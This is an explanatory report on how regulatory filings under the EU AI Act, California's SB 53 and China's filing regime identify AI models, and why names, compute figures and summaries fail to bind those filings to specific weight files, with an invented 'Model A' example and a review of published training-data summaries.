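# Binding regulatory filings to specific model weights and released versions

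## The chain from a training declaration to the model that answers a user

Binding a regulatory filing to model weights means tying what a developer declares about an AI model to one exact set of files, in a way that someone other than the developer can check. A filing here is any declaration about a model that a law or code requires, whether the developer sends it to a regulator, keeps it ready for one or publishes it. The European Union's AI Act has required such filings from developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three US states (California, New York and Illinois) with their own statutes on the most capable models.

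In a typical filing, the developer declares how many operations it took to train a model and what data the model learned from. Developers usually identify the model by a product name. But the responses users receive are generated from a set of files, which the developer can retrain, compress or replace without changing the name. A regulator who wants to act on the declaration has to know which files it covers.

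### Weights, versions and names

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. An algorithm called gradient descent changes the weights in small steps as it works through the training data, as *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) describes. Their final values largely determine how the model behaves. Because the weights change at every step, developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and a long training run produces many of them.

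Pre-training is the large first run on broad data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this run as the start of a model's lifecycle. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model for use, for instance as an assistant that follows instructions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

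*EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, gives a compute estimate for each training phase. Pre-training used about 235,000 hours of chip time at roughly 65.5 trillion operations a second, or 5.5×10²² FLOP. Post-training used 3.6×10²⁰ FLOP, well under one percent of the total. Post-training may still have a large effect, since improvements in capability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name.

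Most customers never handle weights. Their software sends requests over an API (application programming interface), and each request names the model that should answer. Some of these names are snapshots, fixed identifiers for a version that the provider promises not to change. Others are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently chooses. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. A name without a date can also be a snapshot, as claude-sonnet-4-6 is. Companies also use the terms differently. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has entries for a "chat-latest snapshot" that OpenAI moves to a new model every couple of months, which makes it an alias in the sense used here.

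Quantization also creates more versions of a model. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and therefore money. The quantized copy is a variant that behaves almost identically to the original but has different files.

### Four links, and who can see them

Four links connect the filing to the answer a user sees: the declaration to a training run, the run to a final checkpoint, the checkpoint to a released name, and the name to whatever answers a request.

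For the first link, the developer has its computing cluster's logs, but the regulator has only the developer's estimate of training compute. A developer whose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and the Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures with a description of the method. It wants developers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run starts, so the first declaration can be filed before there are any weights for it to identify.

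Companies that build products on a model receive some documentation under EU law, but the public often gets very little information about compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights and found that two met their criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. They counted an earlier release's disclosures toward a later one only where the developer had stated that these still applied. Under that rule, across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the later releases lost 38 disclosure items and gained 28.

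The second link is entirely inside the developer's company, where someone picks a checkpoint, perhaps averages it with others, post-trains it and picks again. The record of which checkpoint came from which, and by what training or conversion, is the model's lineage. If the developer doesn't keep this record, it can't be restored later. Engineers can in principle rebuild ordinary software and regenerate its logs, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training is not deterministic, so the original record is the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from. A regulator may be able to demand the record, but outsiders who have downloaded the weights still face the question "What model is this?", which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts at the centre of the field.

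When a developer releases a checkpoint under a public name, outsiders can inspect the checkpoint itself only if its weights are open, in which case anyone can download the model and compare files. With a closed model, customers and regulators start from the provider's word about which checkpoint the name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only Anthropic identified the version behind its safety evaluations by a fixed name that customers could use to call it. Anthropic received only partial credit because some of its reported figures came from other internal snapshots.

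The remaining link, which customers rely on every day, connects the model name in a request to the weights loaded on a server. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system for post-training DeepSeek models in which engineers treat the served name and network address only as an entry point, and identify the running model from a record stored beside the weights. Customers have no access to such a record. The response they get also depends on more than the weights. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but warns that changes to request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can slightly alter behaviour.

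Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers lets an outsider confirm that the system answering is the one the provider evaluated. The model name in an API's reply is only the provider's assertion. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. When another company hosts the model, even the developer may not know how it is served, since only one of seven hosts published the numerical precision it uses for each model. The regulator therefore sees the declaration and the customer sees the answer, but neither can see the steps between them unless the developer discloses them.

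### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The US standards agency NIST specifies several in *FIPS PUB 180* and calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Changing a single bit in a terabyte of weights will almost certainly change the hash. A regulator can therefore compare a weight file's hash with the one in a filing and treat a match as proof that the file is the one declared. If a release has many files, the developer can list each file and its hash in a manifest. However, hashes can't show that two files are similar, because the hash of a quantized copy is as unlike the original's as that of an unrelated file. They also can't show how much compute went into the weights.

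A digital signature links data to the person or company that signed it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature reveals unauthorized changes to the data, authenticates the signer and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown the statement later. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines signatures with hashes. The developer signs a set of claims about training data, code, settings and hardware, and binds them to the hash of the released file so that nobody can detach the claims and reuse them for another file. The signature does not show that the claims are true, because a developer can also sign a wrong compute figure.

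A commitment lets a developer fix a file now and reveal it later, or reveal it only to an inspector. Lecture notes from Stanford University compare it to a locked, opaque box that Alice hands to Bob. Bob cannot see what is inside (hiding), and Alice cannot change the contents after handing it over (binding). A developer can make a commitment by hashing the weight file together with a random secret number and publishing the result. An inspector who later receives the file and the number can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The random number matters most when the committed value is easy to guess, such as a compute figure, because without it anyone could hash every plausible figure until one matched. It matters less for a weight file, which nobody is going to guess. Even a sound commitment does not show that the committed file is the one on the server.

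### Model A, an invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model, Model A, with 8×10²⁵ FLOP, counting everything up to release. It files a declaration with that figure and sells the model as A-1. To save money, it makes a copy with 8 bits per weight and serves some customers from that copy. In June it trains the release weights further, and in August it trains the June weights further. It continues to sell all these versions as A-1. Each step in this hypothetical example is ordinary practice.

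| Weights | How they arose | Training compute so far | Sold as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release weights | Original training | 8×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |
| 8-bit copy | Quantization of the release weights | 8×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |
| June weights | 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP of further training | 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP | A-1 |
| August weights | 1×10²⁵ FLOP on top of June | 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP | A-1 |

Which weights the original filing describes depends on how they are identified. The name fits all four sets. The compute figure fits the release weights and also the 8-bit copy, since the conversion involves no further training. If the developer had put a hash in the filing, it would have matched only the release weights, and customers on the 8-bit copy would be using a model the filing did not identify.

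The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantization and merging make a model hard to delineate, so it interprets "model" broadly and treats whatever the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. Under this interpretation, all four rows of the table are one model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. This settles who has which obligations, but it does little to help an inspector determine whether last year's declaration applies to a given file.

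The compute figure cannot identify the model either. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% of the reported value, so if a filing reports 8×10²⁵, the true figure may be anywhere from 5.6×10²⁵ to 1.04×10²⁶. The training compute of the June weights is well inside that range. Even an inspector who reconstructed it exactly could not use it to show that the June weights were a different model from the one in the filing.

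### What attaches to the name

Compute thresholds determine which laws apply. Model A was far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before its release, so the updates do not change its class there. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications along with the original training run. The release and June weights are both below that threshold. In August the total reaches 1.05×10²⁶, so A-1 becomes a frontier model under California's definition, although its name stays the same.

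If the August update had started from the release weights instead of the June weights, the total would be 9×10²⁵ and the model would still be under the threshold. An outsider cannot tell from "A-1" which weights the update started from. The California Department of Technology must assess the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

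More developers will approach or cross this line. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She thinks compute is a poor measure, partly because a developer can derive a smaller model that inherits much of a large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, and she would prefer a definition based on capabilities. But that would not solve the identification problem, because a capability test also runs on one particular set of weights.

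Safety reports also depend on which weights they describe. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the statute. If Model A's developer ran its safety tests on the release weights, the results a customer reads in September describe the weights as they were before two later rounds of training.

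The AI Act obliges providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. If Model A's August update was trained on a newspaper's archive, the newspaper might recognise its articles in A-1's answers and consider a copyright claim. But the summary published with the original release would not mention the archive, and the developer could truthfully reply that the summary was correct for the original weights.

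Incident investigations may be affected most, because an investigator needs to rerun the model as it was at the time. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. Suppose A-1 plays a part in a serious cyberattack in September. If the attacker used the August weights, the incident involves a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the 15-day limit applies. If the attacker used the 8-bit copy, the underlying weights took 8×10²⁵ operations to train, and the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Only a record of which files served which requests would settle the question, and the developer would have to have kept it.

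## What regulators' forms ask for to identify a model, and what developers write

Someone investigating the attack involving A-1 would probably start with the developer's existing filings. How useful those are depends on what the law required the developer to provide to identify the model. In nearly every regime, this is a name the developer chooses. Only one of the forms covered here mentions a hash, and developers of closed models can complete that form without giving one.

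### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is the form that mentions a hash. It belongs to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Developers who sign the code's transparency chapter must record everything the form lists, but may use their own layout.

The field for the model's name requires a unique identifier, the name of the wider collection if there is one, and the names of the publicly available versions covered by the documentation. The form's example of a unique identifier is Llama 3.1-405B. Meta released that model in pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, with 8-bit copies of each, so the identifier fits at least four sets of weights. The list of versions can distinguish them if each has a public name. Model A's 8-bit copy, June weights and August weights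 have no separate names, so the developer could fill in the field correctly by writing "A-1" once.

Another field, for dependencies, records part of the model's lineage. If the developer modified a general-purpose model already on the market, it must name that model, and the version if there were several. For example, a company that fine-tunes Llama has to name the version of Llama it used. A developer that builds a product from its own unreleased checkpoints can write "N/A", because those checkpoints were never on the market.

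The "model authenticity" field comes closest to identifying weights. It calls for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, "where available", and suggests "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" if the model is a service. A hash of the weight files would tie the documentation to those files. A URL endpoint is the web address to which customers' software sends its requests, and it doesn't identify any weights. Ordinary web encryption lets customers confirm that they have reached the provider's server, but the provider can use the same address for all its models. It can also load different weights onto the machines behind the address without changing the address or making the form incorrect.

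Developers of closed models also have weight files, and could give the regulator a hash in confidence without revealing anything useful about the weights. The form's distinction between distributed files and services makes more sense for users, since someone who downloads a model needs a hash to check the copy, while an API customer has no file to check. But a regulator could use a closed model's hash in a later inspection.

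The code also exempts many of the developers who could most easily supply a hash. According to its text on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, the documentation measures do not apply to models under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless they pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The suggestion of a hash therefore applies only to a fairly small group of models, namely open models that pose systemic risk and models that people can download under a more restrictive licence.

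The form has three possible recipients: the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that build products on the model). All three may receive the model's name, release dates and dependencies. Only the AI Office and national authorities may receive the authenticity evidence, so a company that builds on downloaded weights is not entitled to the hash under this form. The AI Office gets training compute to two significant figures, national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and downstream providers get no compute figure. For Model A, a national authority would see 10²⁵ for the release weights, the 8-bit copy and the June weights. The figure would change only in August, when the total passes 10²⁶.

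Developers keep the form by default, and the authorities see parts of it after the AI Office requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The code expects developers to give downstream providers the items meant for them without being asked, although OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers to a contact form to request them.

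Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which would help with an incident that comes to light late. Under the code, however, developers answer requests with the information "in its most up-to-date form", so an investigator who wanted to know what the developer had recorded about A-1 in June would have to ask specifically for the older copy.

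### The public summary of training data

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of training content, using the layout in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The fields that identify the model are "Versioned model name(s)", the model's dependencies and the date it went on the EU market. The template's example of a versioned name is again Llama 3.1-405B. The developer must also give the summary a version number and link to any earlier versions. The template has no field for a hash or for compute.

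The description of the data could not uniquely identify the model either. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Commission kept the categories broad to protect trade secrets, and does not require developers to list individual works. It still wants the summary to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

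One summary may cover several models or versions if its content would be the same for each, but the developer must specify which ones it covers. If the data differ, the summary for a later version need only describe the additional training data and include a reference and link to the original model's summary. The full description of a version's training data may therefore be spread across several documents, connected only by names and links.

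The developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market, on its official website and wherever it distributes the model. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Safety reports, high-risk systems and filings outside the EU

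Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must also give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report must describe the versions that are or will be on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, which makes it more informative than a list of names. However, the developer still decides what counts as a version, and the chapter does not require a hash.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must document the whole system, including its version and how that relates to earlier versions. For the EU database, the provider must register the system's trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable. A hash would fit that description, but the Act does not mention one. The version is that of the system, not the underlying model, so if a company builds version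 3 of a hiring tool on A-1 through the API, the tool may stay at version 3 while the weights behind A-1 change twice. ActuIA's *Same Model, Different Safeguards* reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, to 2 December 2027. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's newsletter, *Neural Network* (2026), also lists revised timelines among the changes in the amending package.

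California's SB 53 requires little information identifying the model. Its transparency report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The statute doesn't list a name or version number, although a developer could hardly publish the report without naming the model. New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act along the lines of California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

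In China, companies must file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of filed services with the model's name, the company and the date. Apps built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number. The number is more useful than a name alone because the regulator assigns a unique one to each filing. But it identifies a filing, and a company can keep displaying it after retraining the model.

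| Regime | Identifier required | Hash | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Unique name, names of public versions, dependencies | Suggested "where available" for distributed files | Authorities on request; downstream providers get the names but not the hash |
| EU training-content summary | Versioned names, dependencies, market date | No | Everyone |
| EU Model Report | Description of versions on the market | No | AI Office |
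| EU high-risk systems | System name and version, other unambiguous reference | Not mentioned | Authorities; most database entries are public |
| California transparency report | Release date, languages, types of output | No | Everyone |
| China's generative AI filing | Model name, company, filing number | None in the public lists | Regulator; the lists are public |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

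OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists "GPT-5.5" under "Versioned model name(s)". OpenAI gives no dated snapshot or link to a model card. Under dependencies, it states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model and adds that its disclosures about the kinds and amounts of training data also hold for "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

OpenAI doesn't define the lifecycle, but it probably follows the Commission's broad definition of a model, which includes later training. If so, OpenAI was describing the training data of weights that did not exist yet. The sentence would probably remain accurate anyway, because the categories are so broad. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on an entire newspaper archive, the type of data would still be text and the quantity would still be more than 10 trillion tokens. The Commission's notice allows one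 summary for several versions only if the developer specifies them, and OpenAI specifies only the first.

The summaries that OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra contain the same sentence with the name changed. Most of the other text is also identical, down to the descriptions of the images and audio. Apart from the names, these are the main differences:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
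|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Summary last updated | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Date given for latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Approximate crawling period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Video in training data | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
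| Models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

The dates are the most useful of these for telling one model from another, but even they are imprecise. OpenAI writes that the data for GPT-5.5 include "some data collected no later than February 2026". Read literally, this leaves open when it collected the rest.

The version number of the summary is no more reliable. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined the GPT-5.5 summary on 9 July 2026 and recorded its last update as 26 June. OpenAI's later edition is dated 29 July and labelled "v1", with no link to an earlier one, so a citation of "version 1" would also need a date. The researchers had trouble with the model's own date too. They give GPT-5.5's publication date as 7 August 2025, which is the day OpenAI released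 GPT-5 and more than eight months before the date in OpenAI's filing.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the versioned model name as "Claude Opus 5" and links to the general page for all the company's system cards (its safety and capability reports). The template requires developers to name any marketed models that generated synthetic training data. Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, and says that some of the data came from its own models that are not on the market. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5 on data from employees' use of "internal-only model versions". The summary doesn't name these unreleased models, so readers can't look them up.

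Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 present the opposite problem from A-1, because two names share one set of weights. Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one new model, and says in *Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards against misuse. The Dublin researchers list one joint entry for the pair. A joint summary is reasonable, since the same weights have the same training data. However, the filing doesn't include a hash, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's statement that the weights are the same. With a hash, an outsider who had access to the weights file could confirm it.

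When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request, the system redirects it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to ActuIA. In those sessions, a customer who asked for Fable 5 gets an answer from other weights, whose training data Anthropic describes in a different summary.

### Summaries stored beside the weights

Open-weight developers can avoid much of this by putting the summary with the model files, as the Swiss AI Initiative did for Apertus, its family of open models. The summary lists four models: the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus and an instruction-tuned variant of each. The PDF is in the 70-billion-parameter model's repository on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so readers can download the weights from the same place and hash them.

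Even this does not fully bind the summary to the weights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) links to the PDF on the repository's "main" branch, which shows whatever files are there now. Hugging Face keeps a permanent identifier for every past state of a repository. If the Swiss team put that identifier in the summary for each of the four models, the summary would refer to exact files, with almost no extra work.

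Putting a training-data summary in a model's repository makes clear which model it describes, but the summary may still reveal little about the data. Microsoft's Phi-4 repository, for example, contains a file called "data_summary_card.md" with a structure close to the EU template's. Blankvoort and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary, and they found whole sections missing. Microsoft did not state whether it had trained the model on public data, and wrote only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

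### The Dublin assessment

To measure the quality of the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them. Each answer's score of 1, 0.5 or 0 is multiplied by a weight for importance. The weighted scores contribute to two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores.

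In January 2026 they searched for summaries from the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found none. They found four from smaller organisations and graded those, along with the Phi-4 file, which they counted as a fifth. Apertus came first, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Phi-4 came last, with a D and an F.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By 7 August the Dublin team had found 39 summaries, and the count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker has since reached 80. The lab has graded 64 of them. All six graded OpenAI summaries received a C+ for transparency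 and a D+ for usefulness, and all eight from Anthropic also received a D+ for usefulness. Most of the top-graded summaries come from small European projects that emphasize openness.

These grades are not legal findings. The researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who disclose more than they must, so a summary could meet the law's minimum and still score badly. They also chose the scoring weights themselves. The grades are more reliable for comparing developers, since the same questions apply to everyone.

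The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* includes a question on whether the identifiers are traceable and "point to a single specific model". The question has a weight of 5 on a scale that runs to 25. In the notes on GPT-5.5, the only comprehension problem under general information is that OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps training the model on new data, so the evaluators seem to have accepted "GPT-5.5" as pointing to a single model. They were stricter about synthetic data, noting that the model OpenAI named as its source was "not necessarily uniquely identifiable".

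So even the most thorough public review of these filings checks the quality of names but not whether the filings contain anything that would identify files. The paper recommends that the AI Office add fields for the summary's version and publication date, add a field showing whether the model is new or modified, and create a central website for all summaries. Those changes would make the right document much easier to find, but they would not show which weights it describes.

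### When only part of a family has a summary

The tracker also lists 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it found none. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, which is apt because the number depends on what counts as a separate model.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary only for Luna, according to its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers considered that Sol might not need a separate summary if OpenAI had made it from Luna as the base model and the two didn't differ much, but they couldn't tell from OpenAI's summary whether this was so. They decided to treat such cases as separate models in future assessments, partly because both are leading models that they consider to pose systemic risk. The Luna summary they graded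 dates from July, before OpenAI released the August versions of Sol and Luna.

Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, but it also publishes summaries for broad categories such as the "Gemini Pro family". The lab objects that Google can train members of a family in considerably different ways, so nobody can tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral more often publish a separate summary for each model, and the lab found that these often show important differences within a family. If Google listed the models that each family summary covers, the lab's count of Google's missing summaries might fall or stay the same, but the public can't tell which.

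The tracker has summaries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 three days after the obligation began and presented it as an upgrade of Opus 4, which was already on sale. If Opus 4.1 is a new model, its summary was due immediately, but Anthropic may have until August 2027 if it is an update of Opus 4. The digital-rights group Open Future had warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present releases numbered "4.5" or "3.1" as incremental updates and so extend the grace period.

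### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office is investigating whether developers comply with the summary requirement, according to the Dublin tracker, which cites the news site Euractiv. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and that Mistral did not reply. All three have since published summaries. The researchers also contacted the four small providers whose summaries they had graded. Only the Apertus team answered, confirming the problems and promising to address them in its next summary.

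The timing of OpenAI's summaries suggests that the powers to investigate and fine had an effect. Its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on the EU market and three days before enforcement began. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before that model's launch. An inquiry could also improve the summaries' content, since the AI Office can demand corrections. The office would have a strong case for making OpenAI list the releases that its lifecycle sentence covers, because a summary must already specify them under the Commission's notice. It would be harder to ask for hashes in the public summary, whose template has no field for them, than through the Model Documentation Form. Even then, a developer of a closed model could point to the form's wording and offer a URL.

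### A government order that named products

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. These dates come from a notice written for Claude that the software developer Willison (2026) published on his blog. Both the notice and a report by Quartz (2026) identify the models only by their product names.

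If an export order identifies a model by product name, its reach depends on how the company names its products. An order against Mythos 5 alone would have left the same weights available as Fable 5, behind safeguards that Anthropic controls. An order against a hash of the weights would cover both names, but Anthropic could avoid it by changing a single weight. To cover the model effectively, the government would have to restrict the identified weights and anything derived from them, and it would need the company's lineage records to enforce the order.

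## When a changed model needs a new or updated filing

An order that covers weights derived from Mythos 5 raises the question, for every filing regime, of how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a different one. Developers routinely retrain and convert their models, so they would be filing constantly if every change counted. But if no change counted, a filing could describe weights that customers stopped using years ago. The European Commission and the California Legislature set different thresholds, and both leave much of the judgement to the developer.

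### The EU's lifecycle rule

The Commission's guidelines count everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. This applies both before and after release, and it includes work a contractor does on the provider's behalf. Another company's changes fall under a separate rule.

The Commission's first draft was stricter. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, notes that under the draft a provider's own modifications, such as fine-tuning, could create a new model. The draft would have required Model A's developer to consider in June, and again in August, whether it now had a second model, but the final text does not.

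Under the guidelines, the pre-training run is the boundary between models, regardless of version numbers. Sol, Terra and Luna are probably one model if OpenAI made them from one pre-training run, and three if it used three. The rule is easy to apply if you know which run a release came from, but usually only people who work for the developer know that.

The rule also affects deadlines, because the European Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If Anthropic built Opus 4.1 on Opus 4's pre-training run, the two are the same model on this reading and the later deadline covers both. A provider could therefore keep training an old model and sell it under new version numbers for two years before it had to provide a summary. Open Future's worry about incremental version numbers seems well founded for this reason.

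A distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, is harder to classify. Suppose Model A's developer trains a small "A-1 Mini" from scratch on A-1's answers. A-1 Mini depends on A-1's pre-training run, but it has a large training run of its own and shares no weights with A-1. The guidelines don't settle how to classify such a model, but they do allow the developer to exclude the compute that went into A-1 from A-1 Mini's total.

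The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Updates within one lifecycle

A developer that never has to declare a new model still has to revise its existing filings. It must keep the technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle, so it should raise the compute entry for A-1 from 8×10²⁵ FLOP to 9.5×10²⁵ in June and to about 1.1×10²⁶ in August. The guidelines don't specify how many days the developer has to make these changes. They also don't require a second notification to the Commission, because A-1 had already passed the EU threshold before its release.

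A provider must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Act defines that date as the first time the provider makes the model available in the EU, and under the lifecycle rule, later updates don't restart the ten-year period. If A-1 went on the market in 2026 and its developer was still retraining it in 2034, the developer could discard its documentation of the 2034 weights in 2036.

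The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls for providers to update the public summary of training data when they train the model on additional data that changes what the summary should contain. Updates are due at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is materially significant. For example, if A-1 was released in March and trained on additional data in June and August, the developer could describe both rounds of data in a September update, unless one of them was significant enough to need an earlier update.

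The developer might not have to change the summary in September either, since a newspaper's archive would fit within its broad categories. But the template requires a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, so the newspaper might appear there if the developer had scraped enough text from its site. If the developer bought the archive, the summary could stay accurate without naming the newspaper.

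The Model Report, which signatories of the code's safety chapter send to the AI Office, is tied more closely to the model's risk. Developers must run lighter evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, at "trigger points" that they choose themselves and justify in their safety framework. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they can base these points on criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development or user access. If the evaluation results are worrying, they must investigate further or carry out a full risk assessment, although they can reuse earlier work that still applies.

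OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory applies this. OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. The code also requires a developer that deliberately changes a model to finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market.

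OpenAI will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is considered similarly safe or safer. The six-month check may have little effect at OpenAI's recent release pace. GPT-6 Astra went on the EU market less than five months after GPT-5.5, before GPT-5.5's first check was due.

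These triggers don't match changes to the weights. Giving A-1 access to new tools could require a new Model Report even though the weights haven't changed, while the August training could leave the report unchanged if the developer judged that A-1's capabilities and risks were about the same. An inspector therefore can't tell from a report's date which weights the developer meant.

### When another company changes the model

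Companies that modify someone else's model become its provider, with their own filing duties, only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third as much compute as the original model's training. For Model A's release weights, this is about 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

A company that trains A-1 further has to know which weights it started from:

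| Starting point | Training compute so far | One-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Release weights or 8-bit copy | 8×10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
| June weights | 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| August weights | 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute unknown and impossible to estimate | Unknown | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose a company licenses "A-1" and spends 3×10²⁵ FLOP on further training. That amount would be above the threshold if the company received the release weights, but below it if the company received the June or August weights. All three might be licensed under the same name.

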